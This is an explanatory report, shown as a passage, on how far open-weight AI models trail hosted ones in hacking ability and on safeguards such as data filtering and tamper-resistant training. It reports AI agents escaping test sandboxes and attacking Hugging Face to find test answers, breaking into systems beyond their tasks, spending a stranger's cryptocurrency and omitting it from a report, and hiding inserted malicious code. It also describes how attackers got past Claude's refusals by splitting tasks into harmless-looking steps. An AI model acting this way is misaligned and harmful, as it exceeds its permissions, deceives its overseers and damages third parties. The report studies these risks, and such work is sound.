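Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its guardrails did not block the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone first gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether the model could successfully attack a well-run bank.

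Later measurements differ on how far open-weight models trail the hosted frontier. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by the company's own figures trailed only two of the American models it tested on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the same model six to seven months behind the hosted frontier. In November the testing company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model 81%. In the harder scenario, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

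Models that score within a few percentage points of each other can perform very differently in practice. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked each to adapt it to a new target that the company had set up. The two hosted models succeeded within seven hours, while all three open-weight models failed, one of them after more than 20 hours. This was one exercise by a company that sells security services, but adapting an attack to each new target is what a criminal would need a model to do.

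*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, which are for general capability. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the hosted frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

| Measurement | Capability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
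| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |

All these figures give the age of the hosted models that today's open-weight models can match, but defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's hosted ones. The two are equal only if both groups improve at a steady pace. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI says its four-to-seven-month figure does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps.

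### What shortens the lag and what could lengthen it

A developer behind the frontier can copy some of the leader's work through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model has to be available first, but then anyone who can send it questions can collect millions of worked solutions, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that hosted models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

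Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computation every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth as many operations. Later developers can therefore reach the same capability on much smaller budgets than the pioneers had.

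Running costs also matter, because a criminal pays for every attempt. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. As for equipment, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

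The lag would grow if the leaders withheld their strongest models from the public for longer, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. It would also grow if open-weight developers delayed releases or reduced their models' offensive abilities, as some have begun to do. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive abilities.

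DeepSeek's new risk policy of 3 December 2026 went further. It ruled out publishing the weights of a model that matched the frontier in a dangerous field, unless the company's own analysis found an adequate safety margin. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight one could be released after routine tests. But 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. A single developer's restraint would matter little if a competitor published a similar model a month later, because the lag depends on the first company to publish.

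### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, popularised the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The idea assumes that the capability will spread, so a delay is useful only if people fix weaknesses before it ends.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preparations that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For attacks on hospitals, police work that deters criminals would avoid the harmful use, software updates would defend against it, and backups that get the wards running again would remedy its effects. These measures take different amounts of time, so the same buffer may be long enough for some and too short for others.

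The buffer is often as long as the open-weight lag, but it can differ. If a company offers a powerful hosted model without effective guardrails, the capability is widely available that day and the buffer is gone, no matter how long it takes anyone to publish weights. If the company first gives the model only to people who repair software, they can start work before the public release. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable hosted systems.

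Anthropic restricted access in this way in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. Those tests mostly measure how well a model can build an attack from a known flaw.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these restrictions with Z.ai's two-week delay, since OpenAI and Anthropic have announced no end date for theirs.

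### What defenders have fixed

The Firefox browser is the best-documented case. In February 2026 its developer, Mozilla, began working with Anthropic, whose Opus 4.6 model found 22 flaws that month. Mozilla rated 14 as highly severe and shipped the fixes in Firefox 148. It then got access to a newer model, Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

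Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these flaws, so the gain was in speed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits that gain equally to the model and to the developers' better methods for steering models and filtering out false alarms.

Mozilla has paid staff and can send updates directly to its users, but much of the world's shared software depends on volunteers, and fixes there were slower. By May 2026 Glasswing had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, according to Anthropic figures cited in Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a secondary source. Anthropic noted that the usual 90 days allowed for a fix before a flaw is made public had not yet passed, so the final share may be much higher.

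Mediafax also cites a comparison of 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not admit to the programme. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison implied they would have otherwise. The increase was about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms from outside China, which are probably more similar to them. Anthropic chose the participants, and the comparisons count disclosed flaws, which may not have been repaired. The partners also spent more on looking for flaws during these months. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch's researchers therefore consider it unclear how much the model itself helped find them.

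The benefit reaches outsiders when a partner repairs widely used code, but not when it only strengthens its own network. For example, a researcher with access to Daybreak found two critical flaws in PHP, which runs a large majority of websites, and worked with its maintainers to fix them.

### How much can be patched in four to seven months?

Writing a correction, or patch, protects nobody until people install it. Suppose the share of systems without the patch halves every h months. After t months the exposed share is

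S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the number of exposed systems halves every three months, about 40% (2^(−4/3)) remain exposed after four months and about 20% (2^(−7/3)) after seven. The three-month half-life is assumed for illustration. The nearest published evidence is Anthropic's remark that flaws in company software typically take many weeks or months to repair, which is consistent with quite different half-lives.

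| Half-life of unpatched systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

By the same formula, with a three-month half-life, the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured for 2025 would leave between 25% and 10% of systems exposed when the capability became downloadable. AISI's narrower gap of four to seven months would leave between 40% and 20% exposed, which is 1.6 times as many systems at the short end of the lag and twice as many at the long end.

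The calculation assumes that a patch is available on day one, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If the patch takes three months to write, the exposed share starts halving only then, so it is 79% after four months and 40% after seven. A constant half-life is also optimistic, because the organisations that update quickly are soon patched and those that remain are slower. If 10% of systems never get the patch and the rest follow the original curve, 46% are exposed after four months and 28% after seven. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after it ships a fix because some users are slow to update.

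A patch can help attackers if they see it before users receive it. Firefox's source code is public, so a patch to it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic studied 18 such patches and found a median of 19 days between the code becoming public and the update reaching users. This is fast by industry standards, and Mozilla has since moved its minor updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn patches into working attacks within this interval, for about $1,000 each. The model did not have to discover anything new, so for such flaws the time between publishing a patch and delivering it matters more than the open-weight lag.

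Organisations with old equipment and few staff will be the last to patch. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openly available systems also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because good defences spread easily among organisations able to install them, but hospitals often can't install anything until they have checked that it will not interrupt care. After the wave of serious disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, read the strain on emergency responders as a sign that more people were working to repair the internet. He expects the rise in known flaws to take a long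 time to level off.

### Where defences take years

Software is a favourable case for the adaptation buffer. Once somebody has written a patch, copying it costs almost nothing, and a browser maker can install it on hundreds of millions of machines overnight. The cryptographic changes now under way are slower because some equipment has to be replaced.

Biological defences are slower still. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That speed required billions of dollars and years of earlier research, and most vaccines take much longer to develop. Factories must then produce the doses and health workers must deliver them. A buffer of four to seven months could end before the first trials had finished. Defences that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation in public buildings,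 avoid the wait for a vaccine, but installing them across a country takes years.

There is also no good estimate of the lag for biology. AISI found that the best models already outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and solving problems in laboratory work, but its cyber measurement does not show how far behind open-weight models are at those tasks. If the lag is also only months, restricting a hosted model would give defenders very little of the time they need to prepare biological defences, and most of that preparation would have to begin before the capability appeared.

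## How well do safeguards last in a model anyone can modify?

A buffer of a few months is too short to develop vaccines or replace old hospital equipment. A developer might avoid the problem by publishing weights that lack the dangerous capability. To do this, it must either never teach the model the capability or make the capability difficult to restore. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because people who hold the weights can remove the refusals.

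No known method makes safeguards last completely in a model anyone can modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. A safeguard can still help if removing it is expensive or requires material and expertise that most people with harmful aims do not have.

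### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Safety training comes later and mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge, so a little retraining can restore access to it. If the pretraining text never contained the knowledge, whoever retrains the model has to supply it.

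O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

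To measure the effect of filtering without testing real weapons knowledge, the researchers used public multiple-choice questions about closely related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, their general tests left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the filtered material, so the results don't show what a vaccine researcher would lose by using such a model.

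The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, over 10,000 weight updates. The models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied with a question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the relevant summary. Someone could therefore restore part of the missing ability by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model would add less in this case, because the person could read the search results directly. But human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and models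 that know more about a field may also search it better. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

It is also unclear whether the results hold for much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A larger model may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, and it may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A filter also has to recognise dangerous material in every language in the collection. The experiment tested factual knowledge, but a biological attack also takes practical laboratory skill.

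The evidence from one larger model is less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it roughly halved the text from several biology-related collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had made no such cut. Halving a subject's share of the text is much milder than removing it, which may explain why the result differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suspect that the effect depends heavily on how a developer filters the text, but developers seldom publish how much they removed.

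In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, safety researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, nevertheless consider filtering one of the two most important safeguards for open-weight models. The other is a safety audit in which testers can modify the model as an attacker would.

### Training a model to resist change

Developers have to filter training data before or during the most expensive part of training. Once a model is finished, they can instead try tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a dangerous ability hard to restore. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that questions on a dangerous topic disrupt its internal processing and prevent it from producing a useful answer.

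Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred updates to the weights. One likely reason for the gap is that developers train their models against a narrow range of attacks, and a defence against one kind of retraining can fail against another. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

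Some safeguards fail even when no one attacks them. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but models trained on filtered data did not gain the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing.

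Circuit breaking helped where filtering failed, by preventing models from making good use of a biology passage supplied with the question. Models with both safeguards resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. But no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology text helped them guess the answers.

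Computing costs are a weak obstacle to retraining. The longest retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text may be harder, especially for someone who knows too little about the subject to tell which text is suitable, but nobody has established how large an obstacle this is.

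Developers of open-weight models have published little about such safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families from January to October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI's reported tests of the model's capabilities after hostile retraining. Developers may do more than they report, and the survey predates the Chinese releases of autumn 2026.

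### Releasing models with less hacking ability

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that over the following weeks Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba presented models with reduced offensive abilities.

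Moonshot removed hacking-related data from both the text and the practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores. The new model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so the filtering slowed the growth of downloadable hacking ability but did not reverse it.

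A reduction of this size matters less to someone who can try again. Suppose filtering lowers a model's success rate from 90.5% to 81% per attempt, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is then 1 − 0.19² = 96.4%, against 99.1% without filtering. The benefit is larger if the lower score comes from tasks that the filtered model can never do, since repeating those would not help. A single overall score doesn't show which case applies, or how much of the difference would remain after someone retrained the model on hacking material.

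Tencent limited the security training of its Hy4 model to defensive work, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. When it launched the model on 4 November, Tencent promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety tests later. It had already published the weights of an early version, *Hy4 Preview*. If that version had more offensive ability, the later filtering does not remove that ability from copies people have already downloaded.

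Alibaba took a stronger precaution by introducing its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. People cannot retrain the full model on their own machines, so its safeguards do not have to survive that kind of retraining.

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology. Most chatbot users never need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but programmers need a model that understands how software fails. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so Tencent's defensive training leaves the model with part of what an attacker wants. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the knowledge needed for repair from the knowledge needed for attack. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but that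 no method could eliminate the risk.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested how often the released version refuses harmful requests. These tests reveal little about how the model would behave after users retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical experts, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, so that it almost never refused. They then trained one version, with web access, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

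They compared the retrained models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They also compared gpt-oss on biology with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether releasing it would add much to what people could already download.

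The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three tests. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. It generally outscored the other open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. On most tests, another open-weight model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss.

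The hacking version improved little and scored below o3 throughout. On simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

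SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. Wallace and colleagues thank SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for their feedback but do not publish it, so readers cannot tell whether any of them objected to the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or hacking.

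Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models without retraining those models, whose worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was. But the researchers may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and did not retrain it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

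The tests support the decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025, but they do not show that a stronger open-weight model would be safe. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. A year later, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack that the British and American institutes gave it. The two models were tested on different simulated networks, so the results are not directly comparable, but a developer could hardly rely on the gpt-oss findings for a model like Kimi K3.

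### Safeguards that a hosted service can update

A company that hosts its model can correct mistakes after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

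Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users can write requests that get past a model's refusals, or divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. OpenAI allowed for this in its biology tests by using a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the hosted model. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model, and in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers removed safeguards this way. Blocked users may return under another name.

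These failures make it hard to compare a hosted model with an open-weight one. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the institutes switched off the American hosted models' service-level safeguards in the tests of Kimi K3. The American models' higher scores therefore measure what they can do without those safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help. How much less depends on filters that the developer can strengthen or weaken at any time.

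Hosting also makes data filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous biology out of a hosted model's training data, keep it in a separate database, and give the model access only when a trusted researcher is using it. A model's ability to use information it is given weakens filtering when the model is downloadable, but here it would let legitimate users recover what they need.

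A company can also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the full model without its cooperation. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and researchers know little about how much a developer would have to hide in a large one. Splitting the model also slows it down, because data has to travel between the user's computer and the server.

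### Which risks can each approach lower?

Data filtering is the most promising way to reduce biological misuse by people with little training. They would have to find the missing material and judge its accuracy, which they may be unable to do. In the formula for yearly harm, filtering could lower both the number of people who try and the chance that an attempt succeeds. It would do much less against a government laboratory that has its own experts and data. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a general tendency, such as writing abusive text, which a model can easily relearn.

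The available figures suggest only that removing offensive hacking material from a model may make some attacks fail or take longer, which gives defenders more time. Criminals can still repeat attempts cheaply and retrain the model. Anyone who can download a stronger model from another company can avoid this safeguard altogether.

Refusals and the filter software that some developers publish with their weights mainly prevent accidental harm and misuse by people who will not or cannot modify the model. Those people may be the majority of users, so these safeguards are worth having. Current tamper-resistant training may make modification somewhat harder for a casual attacker, but the results so far give no reason to rely on it against a determined one.

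Worst-case testing can catch a dangerous ability before a model's weights are public, but it lowers risk only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release because of the results. If the tests miss something, the developer can correct the fault for every user at once only if the model is a hosted service.

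## What harm has been observed, and from which kinds of release?

People have misused both downloadable and hosted models, and models under test have broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. The clearest evidence of harm from downloadable models concerns sexual images of children. The best-documented hacking cases involve models running on a company's own servers, partly because the company can see what its models and customers do.

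### Sexual images from downloadable models

In October 2022 the company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public image collection used to train it contained child sexual abuse material. Runway took the model off Hugging Face in August 2024 but could not recall existing copies, and the model still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

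The best figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the charity saw in 2025.

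The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is nearly three times as many per month. AI material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles.

These figures count what analysts found, which may grow faster or slower than what offenders make. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page says the totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the jump from 13 videos to 3,443 does not mean that offenders made 260 times as many. But the page notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which would have made production easier.

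The totals cover AI material from any source, so they do not show what share came from downloaded models. Evidence about the role of these models comes from offenders' own discussions. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models "the tool of choice" for this crime because they run on the offender's own computer, with no limits on requests and no reporting. Offenders also fine-tune them with a small set of pictures and an ordinary home computer, storing the changes in a small separate file. In December 2025 one dark-web forum offered 202 such files, some of which reproduced the likenesses of real child victims already known to the foundation's analysts.

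The same forums warn members against hosted services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, and some ban members who use them. They say a hosting company could keep records and identify users. In this community, at least, monitoring by hosts deters people from using hosted models but also moves them to models that nobody monitors.

A user needs no further skill to cause this harm with an image model, because making the picture is itself the crime. Someone who gets attack instructions from a language model still has to carry out the attack, and may fail. The record of harm from image models is therefore a poor guide to how quickly downloadable language models will cause harm in hacking or biology.

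### Hacking with downloadable language models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that attackers had emailed to government officials. Once installed, it used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting information and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The software sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, which could have blocked those requests, rather than to a copy the attackers had downloaded. The commands were simple enough for a competent programmer to write in advance, so the model probably added little.

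In 2026, a criminal in China gave an open-weight model a larger role in an attack. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* summarises an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The criminal connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and set it to act without asking for permission. The agent found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded a published attack and picked out a vulnerable server. When that attack failed, the agent tried to attack a different product, n8n, and failed again. It chose its targets and tried the attacks within minutes, which would normally take a person many hours.

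This agent raised the number of attempts in the formula for yearly harm, but its chance of success stayed low. The two failures are weak evidence of what a more capable model would do with the same tools. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the criminal may have used that service rather than a private copy.

Criminals can also use models that other people run. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The security company Symantec found that the targets included models that organisations ran themselves. The owner pays for the computing, the attacker stays anonymous, and no AI company can stop the attacker by closing an account. An organisation that downloads a model to keep its data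 private can therefore give criminals access to an unmonitored model.

In December 2025, Transformer reported few known concrete cases of a DeepSeek model causing serious harm, although some cyberattacks had been reported. The two later cases add to the evidence that criminals want to use these models, but neither has a published estimate of the damage.

### Hosted models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

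The group got past the model's refusals by dividing the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the affected organisations. It did not publish the technical traces that outside specialists would need to check its account, and an AI company has some incentive to describe its product as powerful. Transformer reports that leaders of a US House committee asked the heads of Anthropic and Google Cloud to testify about Anthropic's report.

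Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused harm on a much larger scale because its guardrails were weak. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked it to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The IWF's count is not comparable because it includes only images that its analysts have individually assessed as illegal.

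Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026 and announced further restrictions a few days later. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI-made intimate imagery, which took effect on 2 December. Because the company hosted Grok, it could change the service for everyone within days and stop the abuse, but it made the main changes only after two weeks of public anger.

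Hosts also find misuse before any harm has become public. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

### Models that broke out of tests

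In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unnamed model could hack with their guardrails switched off. It had confined them to a computing environment whose only link to the internet was a server for downloading software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently because the answers to the test might be stored there. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) calls this the first publicly documented cyberattack that an autonomous AI carried out from start to finish.

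The attack lasted about four days, and nobody had told the models to carry it out. They combined several flaws in the system that processes uploaded data, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through Hugging Face's internal network. They copied three partial sets of solutions to a different test. METR, which examined the agents' records, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, whereas Help Net Security describes a search for the answers.

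Other developers have had similar failures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In one case, a model published a malicious software package on a public site used by Python programmers, and the package ran on 15 systems.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Irregular, an outside company testing the Muse Spark 1.1 model, had misconfigured the test, giving the model internet access. The model then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta had been offering the model to software developers since 9 July.

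MacCarthy also describes an AISI finding that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. According to security researchers, the open-weight model Kimi K3 left its test environment too, but did not break into anyone's systems. Unintended behaviour of this kind is therefore not limited to hosted models.

Agents can also behave this way when their task does not involve hacking. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data instead broke into the live systems and copied records that were not public. Another model ran out of funds during a programming task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

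The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI were failures of containment. They did not result from public release, and a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented them. They are indirectly relevant to release because they show what capable models can do to real organisations when their safeguards are off, and anyone who downloads a model can turn its safeguards off.

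### Which harms spread?

None of these cases caused the systemic failure that financial authorities fear, in which many organisations stop working at once, but some had features that could make a later case systemic.

| Case | Release | Known scale | How far the harm spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse imagery, 2025 | Mainly downloadable models | 8,029 items assessed by the IWF | Many separate victims |
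| Malware in Ukraine, July 2025 | Open-weight model on a hosted service | Government officials targeted | One campaign |
| DeepSeek hacking agent, 2026 | Open-weight model, possibly hosted | 84 servers found, both attacks described failed | None known |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Hosted | About 30 targets, a few breached | Separate breaches |
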